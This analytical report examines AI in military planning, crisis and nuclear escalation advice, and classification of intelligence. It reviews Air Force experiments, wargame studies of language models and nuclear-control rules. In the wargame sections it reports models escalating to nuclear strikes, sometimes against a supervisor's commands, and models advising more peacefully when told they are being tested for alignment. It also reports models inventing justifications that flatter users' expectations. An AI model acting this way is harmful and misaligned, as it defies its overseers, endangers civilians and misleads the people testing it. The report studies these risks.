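Major General Robert Claude (no connection to the AI model) was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Reviewers need more expertise to catch subtle errors than absurd ones.

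Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still judged in July 2026 that AI was unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably without experienced planners. Their judgment can be consistent with AI accuracy "on par" with humans if the humans in the experiment were not very accurate either. The next experiment suggests that people are not very accurate under this kind of pressure.

That third experiment, in September 2025, required whole courses of action and added British participants. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

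The gap between 97 and 48 looks decisive, but it compares the best of several machines with typical human performance. Henley gives no average for the machines, no result for the best human crew and no number of plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

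- The organisers deliberately took people outside their training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.
- Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company with the 97 percent score had cleaned and reformatted all of it for its software.
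- Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan, and none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Some of these caveats also count in the software's favour. Wars put people in unfamiliar situations with too much to read, and Ohlund said the crews forgot or misremembered material that the best systems retained. The speed advantage appears in all three experiments and is probably real. The evidence for an advantage in quality comes mainly from one comparison. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

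### Agents at a Marine school and a newer Air Force trial

A Marine battalion has far fewer planners than Central Command, so agents that can do some of a planner's work could matter more to the battalion. Marine officers have started to build them. The Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* describes how the Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches captains, had planned a single 90-minute lecture on AI in the summer of 2025. By February 2026, its students were using AI tools and agents in their final amphibious planning exercise. They had built the tools themselves, with no budget or additional staff. The following month, the Marine Corps held a workshop that covered AI for mission planning, where staff demonstrated models that simulated battlefield scenarios (Miller, 2026, *Marine Corps Base Quantico hosts Generative AI Workshop*).

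Captains who can build an agent for their own planning problem are likely to build something useful because they know the problem. They are less likely to test it well, and the next officer in the job may not know what the builder left out. The Pentagon's Agent Network is instead meant to offer agents through a common network so that units do not each have to build their own, according to MeriTalk. Edwards (2026) notes in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the department has promised operational evaluation.

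The Air Force described its latest DASH experiment in September 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a member of the Space Force led the crew and that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenarios. Ohlund said the work focused on game theory and would move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The release contains no figures for speed or validity. Perhaps the Air Force is withholding them, but it is also hard to say what share of plans is valid when the problem has no right answer.

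### What the scores leave out

In COA-GPT's simulated battle, the enemy held the same crossings in every run. A real enemy commander who was attacked at one bridge might move the artillery, blow up the next bridge or counterattack. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge the problem and want future simulations to include enemy commanders with their own intentions. Until then, a high score partly reflects how well a plan exploits the enemy's fixed behavior.

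Every simulator also leaves things out. The third DASH simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves. Larger models of whole campaigns, such as TACWAR and STORM, have a longer history, but Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few military models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated. Armed forces use them anyway because they help to structure a decision and challenge assumptions. That seems a reasonable use for a doubtful model when officers compare three or four plans and argue about the results.

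Using software to draft plans becomes riskier when it generates hundreds of them and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that 300 plans are equally good and that the simulator's score for each is typically off by five points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the top plan will on average look about 14 points better than it is, because it is the plan the simulator overrates most. Generating more plans increases this overestimate unless the simulator also improves.

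Someone also has to decide what counts as valid. Henley's releases name neither the judges nor their criteria. Experienced officers can tell whether an aircraft has enough fuel or a plan breaks a rule, but they find it much harder to tell whether the plan would win. They may reject a good idea because it is unusual. Many senior American officers doubted General Douglas MacArthur's plan to land at Inchon in 1950, which succeeded partly because the North Koreans did not expect it.

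Scores cover only the plans the software produced. COA-GPT could not propose waiting, withdrawing, digging in or feinting, because neither of its commands allowed for that. In the second DASH experiment, the task was to find a weapon to destroy each target, so leaving a target alone was not an option. A commander who sees 300 options may reasonably feel that the staff has considered everything, even if all 300 are answers to the same narrow question.

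An enemy with access to a similar model could use it to predict the recommendations a commander receives. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a study published by Marine Corps University, lists predictable results among the problems that earlier research has not solved.

### Judging whether a tool fits the decision

Probasco and colleagues offer commanders a framework for deciding when to rely on such software. The framework covers the software's scope, its data, and how people work with it.

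Scope means the uses for which developers built and tested the tool. A system trained in one setting can fail in another, so a program that finds flooded buildings in images of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Tools with no clear limits, such as chatbots that answer any question, can lead officers to use them for tasks nobody has tested. A program that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may also be unsuitable for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice when a summary omits a warning sign.

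The framework's most useful distinction is between predictions based on physical laws and predictions about people. Once a ballistic missile's engine has burned out, its path depends mainly on its position, its speed, gravity and air drag. Radar can measure position and speed directly, and engineers can check their equations against test flights. More measurements improve the prediction, and predicting where the missile will land does not change its course. Missiles that can manoeuvre are harder to predict. Weather also follows physical laws and has a long record of observations, yet forecasts are reliable for only about a week.

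An enemy commander's next move depends on beliefs, fears and orders that no sensor can observe directly. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to tossing a fair coin, where thousands of tosses will show that heads comes up half the time but not how the next toss will land. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who chooses at random with equal odds will win a third of the time, however well a program has studied them. Real commanders have habits, so software can sometimes do better than chance, but a commander who suspects that someone is using those habits to predict their moves has a reason to change them.

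The second concern is data. Human behaviour is hard to record, and simulated data helps only if the simulation is accurate. The available data may also be skewed, because units with poor radios report less, one busy sensor can supply most of it, and enemies hide and deceive. War also provides few examples. An image classifier can learn from millions of photographs, but a model of popular uprisings would have hundreds of examples at most. Probasco and colleagues conclude that where observations are this scarce, traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI.

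This conclusion dates from April 2025 and may be somewhat out of date, since current language models can draw on a great deal of military history and reason about the details of one case, much as an analyst does. It still seems right that these abilities don't add to the wars available to learn from or reveal what a particular general intends.

The brief warns that language models can invent justifications for their advice, and that these tend to suit what the user expects. Such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Users also bring biases, including automation bias and the habit of looking for evidence that supports what they already think. Organisations may cut staff or time because the software seems easy to use. As a better model, the brief points to the Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that can fire by itself but that crews allow to do so only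 under strict conditions.

Probasco and colleagues recommend five safeguards:

- Commanders should set the time, place and circumstances in which a staff may use a tool, and should be able to withdraw permission when conditions change.
- Operators should train and qualify on the tool, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions.
- Leaders should keep certifying that the whole unit uses it properly, and should share performance records with specialists in testing.
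- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, similar to the safety officers it already has for weapons.
- Units should record errors and harms in a central repository, and the military should publish some of the reports. This might also help another country recognise a malfunction that looks like an attack.

All five concern people and organisations, because Probasco and colleagues assume that technical fixes will not be enough. The five would help most against misuse of a tool. A qualified operator in a certified unit could still accept a plausible plan based on a bad assumption about the enemy.

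### An invented campaign plan

The following campaign and its numbers are invented. A corps has orders to seize the river port of Arlen within 20 days, before the rains, so that ships can bring in food. Its software proposes Plan A, a crossing just north of the port, and Plan B, a slower approach through marshes to the south. It estimates a 71 percent chance of success for Plan A and 64 percent for Plan B.

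Both figures depend on whether the enemy's armoured reserve stays in place for the first two days. The software estimates a 77 percent chance that it will.

| Plan | If the reserve stays | If it moves | Overall, with a 77% chance that it stays | Overall, with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, northern crossing | 85% | 25% | 71% | 55% |
| B, southern marshes | 66% | 58% | 64% | 62% |

Plan A is better only if the chance that the reserve stays is above about 63 percent. Suppose the 77 percent estimate comes from 13 earlier battles, in ten of which the reserve stayed put. Even if the battles were independent and the reserve had the same chance of staying in each, that record would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 50 to 92 percent. The enemy is also watching, and bridging equipment on the northern road would give the reserve a reason to move, so choosing Plan A may itself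 reduce its chance of success.

The software deserves more trust when it works out how long the bridge will take to build, how much fuel the crossing needs and which trucks should carry the ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could draft an ammunition delivery plan in minutes. But they note that the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so the corps would still need to check what its units really have.

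Neither plan includes a smaller harbour 40 kilometres up the coast, because the objective in the prompt was to seize Arlen. The order was meant to bring in food, and an officer doing the mission analysis might have asked whether the other harbour would work instead.

Under CSET's safeguards, the commander could authorise the tool for bridging, fuel and supply, but allow its forecasts of the enemy only as material for a wargame in which an officer plays the other side. The permission would lapse if the rains came early, because the river would no longer match the tool's data. Qualified operators would show how the ranking changes with the assumption about the reserve, and the unit's certification would test whether they do this under pressure. The responsible AI officer would record the 77 percent forecast and what the reserve did, adding a fourteenth case to the data.

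## Advising leaders on escalation, war and nuclear use

A president has much less evidence about whether a nuclear-armed rival will back down than a corps commander has about whether the enemy's reserve will move, because the commander can consult a record of earlier battles. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and none has ever used one against an opponent that could respond with its own. The crises historians can study, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, all ended without nuclear use, so they are weak evidence of what would push a leader to order it.

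Aims are less settled at the strategic level. A corps receives its objective in an order, but a cabinet deciding whether to go to war may disagree about whether it most wants to protect an ally, preserve its reputation or stay out of the fighting. Software that ranks the options would then have no agreed way to weigh these aims against each other. Many of the options are also signals. A government might send an aircraft carrier to deter an attack, and the rival might take it as preparation for one. Whether the move works depends on what the rival's leaders believe, and the move itself changes those beliefs.

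Mistakes are also harder to undo. Officials could call back the boarding party when they discovered the false report about the Chinese ship, but no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Because real cases are so few, most of the evidence on AI at this level comes from simulated crises.

### The 2024 experiments and a reply

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

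They sorted actions into six levels of severity, x = 1 for de-escalation up to x = 6 for nuclear attack, and scored each action as follows:

score = 2^x − 4

On the escalation scale, a peace offer scores −2, a show of force 4 and a nuclear strike 60. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 simulated days. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In simulations with a neutral start, GPT-3.5 used them about once per simulation, or in roughly one of every 500 actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 percent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

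These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept. But their hypothesis about the cause could still apply to newer models. Scholars of international relations write more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down, so a model trained on their work may have learned more about escalation.

The study had no human players to compare the models with, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research, divided into 48 teams. Each team advised the US President in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which a carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats. In the second half of the game, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately,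 with each model simulating whole teams.

Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did. GPT-4 matched the humans on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Some of the remaining differences were worrying. The players' instructions in the President's briefing were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, which Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their recommendations.

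Both teams advised caution about using such models for real decisions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that calls for restrictions were premature because users could reduce the problem with simple changes. They reran a simplified version of the eight-country game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Lowering the temperature setting, which makes the model's output less random, cut the score by up to 48 percent.

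This is decent evidence that users can partly control an adviser's tendencies. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. A user who can make a model less aggressive with fewer than 50 words can presumably also make it more aggressive.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including some built for step-by-step reasoning. In simulations, models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

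### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate game. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The two sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war and were presented as descriptions without numbers. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one, and only that side knew the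 replacement was an accident.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents backed off after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the accident rule escalated it to full nuclear war. One of these began as nuclear strikes that GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited to military targets". A real leader could receive similar advice, and it would omit the main danger, that the strikes might not stay limited.

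Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight matches. Payne concludes that a model which looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another. But there were few matches, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

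A larger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession lost territory and got little in return. These rules partly explain the absence of concessions, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming. Real leaders can trade concessions, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over missiles in Cuba and Turkey.

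Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that some historical grounding is desirable, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently given the same descriptions. This is a good reply to the claim that the setting determined everything, but it leaves open how often the models would have used nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded compromise.

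### Civilian targets, real countries and newer models

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the eight-country game to measure whether models choose unlawful targets. In this version, six fictional countries fought a 14-turn air war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 of the 90 simulations.

The 30 available actions included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The benchmark counts civilian strikes per simulation and assigns each dual-use or civilian strike an estimated death toll based on three historical attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths and a strike on a hospital as 210.

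All three models struck civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. The average estimated toll per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. Six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns could take at most 252 actions per simulation, so these strikes were a small share of them. But an adviser should not recommend deliberately attacking a hospital full of patients, even occasionally. The menu of actions was artificial, since no competent staff would offer a commander a refugee camp as a target. Drinkall presents the casualty figures only as a way to compare models, and the comparison suggests that the choice of model affects the risk to civilians.

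*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real countries, whereas most of these games used invented ones. It is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

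In the escalation scenarios, models recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. They recommended a nuclear threat much more often. The combined rate for nuclear use and threats ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude never recommended nuclear use, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

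The models' answers were also inconsistent. All five runs of the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language affects models' advice on nuclear use. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a launch was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40 percent of English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended launching in most runs, whatever the language. The prompt presented the crisis as a board game, told the model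 to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent used this framing because several models refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so the launch rates are better evidence of the effect of language than of what these models would normally advise.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers the newest models in this literature. Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how willing they would be to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment used all 32 combinations of low or high chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

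That sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models moved in the same direction. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths mattered most for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight on civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. Chupilkin notes that this does not establish deception. Still, a model may give more peaceful advice when an official is obviously testing it than it would in a crisis.

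### How well the games predict real advice

Across these experiments, fairly small changes in the set-up had large effects.

| What changed | Models | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying this is an alignment test | 20 models | Willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100 | Chupilkin |
| Instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches fell from 93% to 37% with the same English prompt | Touchent |
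| Instruction to write down de-escalation strategies first | Mistral-7B | Average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Sentences saying survival is at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points | Jensen and colleagues |
| North Korea instead of the United States as the country advised | Eight models | Nuclear options rose from 10% to 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
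| Scenarios with a deadline | GPT-5.2 | Median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale up to 1,000 | Payne |

Some of these changes should affect advice. A deadline is a fact about the crisis, and North Korea's position differs from America's, so Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the difference in advice a bias. The language a model reasons in should not affect whether a launch is wise. But the rate rose from 40 percent in the main experiment to the 93 percent in the table when the prompt told the model to do all its analysis in English, the language of the prompt.

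The roles are also unrealistic. In most of these games the model is the leader, while in practice it would more likely draft a memo that several people read before a leader sees it. Those people might remove a reckless option, or they might pass it on, as happened with the report on the Chinese ship. Rivera and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that leaders who come to rely on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought, leaving it effectively in charge. That is plausible, but none of these experiments gave human leaders advice from a model and measured what they then did. This seems the most important gap in the evidence.

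Jensen and colleagues defend their multiple-choice format by saying that it lets them change one thing at a time and that real planners also give leaders a set of options. They checked the format by rerunning some questions with "none of the above" added. Models chose that option in 19 percent of the escalation answers and 14 out of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, so the original options had made them look less cooperative than they were.

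The lack of real stakes is a weakness of human wargames too, since the experts in the Taiwan game knew that nobody would die. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, though it is unclear what difference this made. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. If so, real stakes would change a model's behavior less than a person's, and wargames might predict a model's real advice better than they predict a general's.

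Comparisons with people give mixed results. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of American students in simulations on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so the second-round figures are about what random picking would produce. But the students were not experts, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

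The explanations in that study were mostly about stability and cooperation. GPT-5.2 took part in that study and also in Payne's games, where it used nuclear weapons in every match with a deadline. Neither result seems to estimate what the model would advise in a real crisis. The experiments are much better evidence that its advice would depend on who wrote the prompt and how. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he defends the games as a way to study strategy and to prepare for leaders who get advice from AI.

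### Whether leaders should use AI in deciding on war

The case for AI support starts from the weaknesses of human leaders. People under pressure look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, give too much weight to vivid events and often tell their superiors what they want to hear. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on one informant, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not questioned themselves. Software that traced each claim to its source might have made this clear to officials reading summaries of the intelligence.

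AI can also read more than any human staff and simulate a crisis many times. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at US European Command who gives an AI reports of Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Lamparth and colleagues discourage real-world use of current models, but accept that cheap simulations could let governments test more approaches to deterrence and find ways to avoid accidental escalation. Small countries with few specialists might benefit most.

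The opposing case is that people need to argue over a decision on war, and that AI can weaken the argument while appearing to inform it. Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Many favoured air strikes at first, but the group moved towards a blockade over several days. A model could have produced a well-written case for air strikes on the first morning. Elbaum and Panter themselves note that crises often require leaders to imagine the other side's position, or to slow down so that tempers can cool.

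AI could distort these discussions. If a model simulates the advisers, it may leave out their disagreements, as it did in the Taiwan game. If it gives different answers to the same question, an official can keep asking until it gives one they like, then show the leader only that answer. Whoever writes the prompt also gains influence that nobody else in the room can see. Jensen and colleagues add that, over time, tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

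A leader surrounded by flatterers might still be better off with a model, but much depends on how it is used. A model can find evidence against the leader's preferred option or list what nobody knows about the rival, which gives people more to debate. A numerical estimate, such as a 70 percent chance that the rival will back down, tends to end the debate even though nobody has a good way to check it. The same model could do both, and a leader in a hurry is likely to want the estimate.

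### Rules on AI and nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have mostly tried to preserve human authority over nuclear use, and most of their rules concern the final decision.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in Lima the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a first for the two countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. The Lima statement is a political commitment with no inspections, and neither side could easily check the software in the other's command posts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is not even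 a method for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

The US Congress adopted a similar principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, declaring that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision. This statement of policy contains no detailed list of forbidden uses. The Pentagon had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decision. The word "informing" extends that promise to warning and advice, but a later administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress.

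Some legislators want a firmer rule. A 2023 bill backed by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require human oversight of nuclear launches (Rivera et al.). In 2026 a Senate committee approved a ban on letting AI decide a launch, as part of a larger bill, but committee approval does not make it law. A separate proposal concerns AI in nuclear targeting. Planners choose the targets in each option long before a President has to choose between the options.

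A ban on AI making decisions would apply to very little of this process. The answers in the table are based on an ordinary reading of such a ban, and some could change depending on its exact wording.

| Step | What AI could do | Would a ban on AI deciding a launch cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, months or years ahead | Propose targets and strike options | No, though a limit on nuclear targeting might |
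| Warning | Classify satellite and radar signals as an attack | No |
| Assessment | Estimate what the rival intends | No |
| Advice | Summarise, rank or leave out options | No |
| Decision | Order the launch | Yes |
| Execution | Pass on the order or release the weapons | Only if the ban also covers acting without an order |

The gap probably matters most in missile warning, because a President might have only minutes to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new and imperfect. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into one confident assessment might have avoided the error, or it might have left him with no independent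 source to check it against.

A warning system can be highly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it reports an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and that the system always detects one but also raises a false alarm once every ten years. Only about 1 percent of its alarms are then real, even though it works correctly on nearly every day of the decade. In a tense crisis a real attack is more likely, so an alarm means more, but people must judge how much more because the software cannot determine that from past data. A President who hears only that a highly accurate system has detected an attack could easily believe the opposite of what the evidence supports, even if the decision to launch is left entirely to humans.

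Extending the ban to all warning software would rule out better software that could reduce false alarms, and automated sensors have been part of nuclear warning for decades. A more useful rule might require that any alarm be based on at least two independent kinds of sensor and that trained officers be able to see the data from each. A minimum rule for AI advice would be to tell the President which parts of a briefing a model wrote and whether the model gave the same answer when asked again.

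## Using AI to decide what is secret

Intelligence about an air-defence battery or a mislabelled school helps only the people who are allowed to see it. Armed forces classify information by giving it a level of secrecy and limiting it to people with the matching clearance. The Pentagon now wants AI to take over part of this work. During the war against Iran, American aircrews used intelligence that AI had converted to a lower level of secrecy.

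### How information becomes secret

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), a presidential order published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets the main American rules for classifying information. It defines three levels by the harm to national security that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

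Original classification is the first decision that something is secret. Only an original classification authority can make it: the President, the Vice President, an agency head or another formally designated official. The official must establish that the government controls the information, that it belongs to one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and that disclosure could cause damage the official can identify or describe. The official also sets a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most within 25, with exceptions for human sources and the designs of weapons of mass destruction.

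Whether the government controls the information and which category it fits are close to questions of fact, while the damage test is a forecast of what a foreign government could do with the information. Army G-2's *Classification Management Tool*, a standard method from the Army's intelligence staff, also separates them. It covers control and category first, then uses a further series of questions to distinguish damage from serious and grave damage. Under the order, an official with significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified, and one with doubt about the level should choose the lower one.

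Most classified documents get their markings through derivative classification, in which a person who quotes or summarises secret material applies its markings to the new document. This requires training but no special authority. The person can also consult a classification guide, which lists facts about a programme and the level for each. The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), require every paragraph to carry its own marking and the whole document to carry the highest one.

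An ordinary program could copy existing markings and pick the highest, but AI becomes useful when a report expresses classified information in different words. Suppose a classification guide lists a radar's existence as unclassified and its range as Secret. A report that the crew "first saw the aircraft at 310 kilometres" may reveal the range without using the word "range". A keyword search would miss this, but a language model might catch it.

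Downgrading lowers a record's classification level, and declassification removes the classification. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt material such as the names of informants or war plans still in force. Agencies therefore check old files for such material before the deadline.

| Step | Who takes it | Does it need a judgement about harm? |
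|---|---|---|
| Original classification | A designated official | Yes: whether disclosure would do damage, how much and for how long |
| Writing a classification guide | An official with original authority approves it | Yes, in advance, for every document the guide will cover |
| Derivative classification | Anyone who reuses classified material | Little if the source or guide is clear, more if it is ambiguous |
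| Downgrading or early declassification | The original official, a successor, a supervisor or a delegate | Yes: whether the harm is still likely |
| Automatic declassification | No one, since it follows from the date | None for the date, but exemptions need one |

### Intelligence for drone crews over Iran

On the first day of the war against Iran, US Air Force special operations staff realised that Iranian air defences threatened MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft. Some of the relevant intelligence was Top Secret. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a crew. His team used AI "bots" to convert it to Secret and deliver it in two to three seconds, according to Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026). A Reaper cruises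 at about 230 miles per hour, so under the old process it could have flown roughly 75 to 115 miles before its crew received a warning.

Conley said data indicated that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days, but he gave no number. Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reapers by then. That figure alone does not show how many more would have been lost without the tool, and no error rate for the conversions is public. Conley described the humans as "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". At two or three seconds per item, a person could watch the flow but could hardly read each item before it reached a cockpit.

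It is unclear what the conversion involved. The bots may have lowered the classification of a fact, which only an authorised official can do under Executive Order 13526. It seems more likely that they produced a Secret version that left out whatever made the original Top Secret. For instance, a launcher's location might be only Secret, while the satellite or informant that revealed it is Top Secret. The order encourages officials to prepare versions that can circulate at the lowest possible level. If a classification guide already listed such locations as Secret, the software was doing derivative classification very quickly. It could still make a damaging mistake, such as including an exact time that showed which satellite had been overhead.

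This is probably close to the best case for automation. The data is narrow, delay can lead to the loss of an aircraft, and a mobile launcher's position soon goes out of date. Senior officers' public caution about AI has focused on weapons. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told troops to be "very careful" about using AI in delivering lethal force. But software that converts intelligence also influences the use of weapons, because it affects what the people firing them know.

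### The ACME pilot

The Pentagon has for years wanted to automate routine classification. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) described the department's search for a tool to help set classification levels and redact documents for readers with limited access. The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023) reported on a later project to tag complex documents with the correct markings.

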